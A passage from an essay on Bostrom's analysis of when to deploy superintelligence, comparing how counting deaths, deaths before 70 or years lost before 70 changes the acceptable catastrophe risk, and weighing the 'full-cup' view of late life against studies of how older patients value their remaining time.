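The table compares the measures. Its middle row counts only whether people reach 70, as a strict threshold view does, and assumes that about 7.6 billion people are under that age.

| What counts | Loss from a year's delay | Loss from a catastrophe | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 62 million | 8.2 billion | 0.76 points |
| Deaths before 70 | 29 million | 7.6 billion | 0.38 points |
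| Years lost before 70 | 825 million | 300 billion | 0.28 points |

Only the first row is based directly on published totals. The other two depend on the rounded ages at death, so they are rough estimates. All three rows leave out the people who would still die each year after a successful deployment. Allowing for those deaths lowers the first figure to about 0.7 points and the last to about 0.2.

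Counting only years before 70 thus makes a delay worthwhile with roughly a third of the reduction in risk otherwise needed. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a fifth in the first year, it drops by four percentage points, far more than is needed to justify waiting on any of these measures. If it falls by only a fiftieth, it drops by 0.4 percentage points, which is too little to justify waiting by head count but enough when counting years lost before 70.

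The measures also diverge later, after the easy improvements in safety are over. In the example where the risk falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is about eight years by head count and about 14 years if only life before 70 matters. Both figures assume that each further year of delay causes the same losses, although the people now alive would be getting older.

Some of the people who die during a delay are young children. Children under five make up about 8 per cent of the world's population and about 8 per cent of its deaths. Anyone who gives priority to the shortest lives must count those children too. But a delay gives governments time to save many of them with vaccines, clean water and treatment for malaria, none of which requires superintelligence.

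### A cup that fills at seventy

Ignoring all life after 70 is an extreme form of what Bostrom calls the full-cup view. On this view, a person is like a cup that life fills in about seventy years, and more years add little after that. It implies that dying at 40 is bad, but that living to 120 is not much better than living to 75.

Bostrom distinguishes the full-cup view from the fair innings argument, which he takes to be about fairness between people, with a norm that rises if other people live longer. The full-cup view is about how much extra years are worth to the person who lives them. Suppose an 80-year-old man who enjoys his life is ill, and nobody else needs the drug that would cure him. A supporter of the fair innings argument can agree that ten more years would be very good for him and that he should get the drug, but on the strictest full-cup view, the drug would do him almost no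 good.

Bostrom concludes that the full-cup view would make the best date significantly later. One reason is that the view removes most of the benefit of very long lives, although a successful deployment could still make life before 70 much better. The young also count as worse off, because the old have already filled their cups and the young may not. A catastrophe becomes worse for the young relative to success, since they would risk most of their valuable years to gain extra years that are worth little, while the old have almost nothing at stake either way.

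We can estimate the effect on the 20-year-old by giving years after 70 no value at all. Suppose that at present death rates three-quarters of 20-year-olds reach 70 and the others die at 54 on average. She can then expect 46 of the 50 years between 20 and 70. After successful deployment, with a yearly risk of 1/1,400, she can expect 49.1 of them. Her highest acceptable risk is:

1 − 46/49.1 = 6%

If she lived in a poorer country and could expect only 44 of those years, her limit would be about 10 per cent. In a safer country it would be below 6 per cent, since she would already be very likely to reach 70. The limit was 96 per cent when every year counted equally.

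Under this weighting, a woman of 80 has no stake in the decision, because neither nine more years of life nor 1,400 would have any value. Only the younger woman's interests then count in the two-woman example, and the best delay rises from four months to about 11 years. That is slightly longer than the best delay for her alone when every year counts equally, so most of the increase comes from leaving the older woman out.

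The limit would rise again if successful deployment also doubled the quality of each year before 70. The younger woman's limit would then be 53 per cent, even if years after 70 counted for nothing. A full-cup view therefore doesn't rule out a risky deployment when life before 70 is poor.

The low limit also depends on giving years after 70 almost no weight. Suppose each of those years counts a hundredth as much as an earlier one. A successful deployment gives the 20-year-old about 1,350 expected years after 70, which then count as much as 13.5 earlier years, and her limit rises from 6 per cent to about 26 per cent. If years after 70 count a tenth as much, her limit rises to about 74 per cent.

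If all years after 70 have the same positive weight, however small, the 80-year-old's limit returns to the original 99 per cent. All her remaining years come after 70, so the weight applies equally to the nine years she is risking and the 1,400 she might gain. Bostrom describes later years on the full-cup view as having much less value, rather than none. A moderate version of the view could therefore leave the old nearly as willing to gamble as they are when all years count equally.

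### Is late life worth less, or only ill health?

Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks it confuses old age with the problems that usually come with it. Many 85-year-olds are in pain, have lost friends and can no longer do what they used to enjoy. They may not much want another ten years like that, but they might feel differently if they were strong again, with their friends alive and much to look forward to.

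Evidence from people choosing between states of health partly supports him. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* reports on interviews with Australian adults about imagined illnesses. Almost half preferred living in a very poor state of health to dying at once, but wanted less time in that state rather than more, a pattern researchers call maximal endurable time. The point at which more time became unwelcome ranged from three months to two years. Severe illness can therefore make extra time lose its value, and a person of 30 could reach that point as easily as one of 80.

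*Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998), which Bostrom cites, gives more direct evidence about old age. It reports interviews with 414 patients at four academic medical centres. Two-thirds would give up hardly any time for better health. Only 31 per cent rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, which means that many of those two-thirds did not think their lives were going especially well. They would have had no reason to keep their remaining time if it had been worthless to them.

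On average, patients regarded a year in their current health as equivalent to 9.7 months in excellent health, a weight of 0.81. But 6 per cent would have accepted two weeks or less in excellent health instead of a year as they were. One in five of the people who made decisions for patients underestimated the patient's answer by at least three months. Tsevat and colleagues concluded that doctors should ask very old patients directly, because neither other people's guesses nor statistical predictions were reliable.

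That is a good reason not to assume that a particular old person has had enough life. It is weaker evidence that a year at 80 is worth as much as a year at 30, because each patient compared two ways of spending the near future, and nobody compared a year of late life with a year of youth. The study also left out patients who could not be interviewed or did not understand the task, and some of them may have been in much worse health.

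Other studies give mixed results. *Preferences for health-related quality of life*, a review of how such preferences vary with age, includes a Dutch study in which older people were willing to give up fewer years for better health, and a Chinese study in which older groups valued the same health states more highly. A second Dutch study found no significant relationship with age. These results do not suggest that older people treat their remaining time as worthless.

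People may also be reluctant to give up time because of a general belief about the importance of staying alive. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* reports that five research groups found that people who care more about prolonging life give up fewer years. Someone who thinks one should stay alive no matter what may refuse to trade any time, even if she enjoys her life very little. We should therefore not treat her answer as an exact measure of how good her life is for her.

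Without relying on illness, a defender of the full-cup view could argue that a healthy person of 75 has already had most of what makes a life worthwhile, such as love, work and watching her children grow up, and that further years mostly repeat it. This is plausible for some people, but many good experiences, such as meals with friends, keep their value when repeated. The argument also does not answer Davies's question of whose lives are supposed to be complete by 70.

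A better argument for counting very distant years less comes from McMahan's account of how bad death is. A woman of 20 may have few psychological ties to the person she would be in 900 years, who might remember almost nothing of her present life. If so, those years may matter less to her now than next year does. But this argument does not support a cap at 70, because it reduces the value of the far future for people of every age without making the next few years less important to the old. A woman of 80 is closely connected to her life at 81, probably more closely than a woman of 20 is to her life at 75.

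Many people also see no appeal in living for centuries. One reader of Bostrom's paper observed that societies give extreme longevity no priority, and asked what the models would imply if significant life extension had almost no value. The case for deployment would then depend on better health, better lives and fewer early deaths. If deployment left everyone's life expectancy at 40 more years but doubled the quality of those years, Bostrom's simple formula would give a limit of 50 per cent. But people who reject a life of 1,000 years may be imagining centuries of frailty or loneliness, so their answers don't show how valuable those years would be in good health and good company.

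The full-cup view is therefore a poor basis for giving old people no say in the timing of superintelligence. Bostrom's objection to it is strongest for the years just after 70, which old people can describe from experience, and weaker for the centuries after that, which nobody has lived through and which provide most of the benefit in his models.
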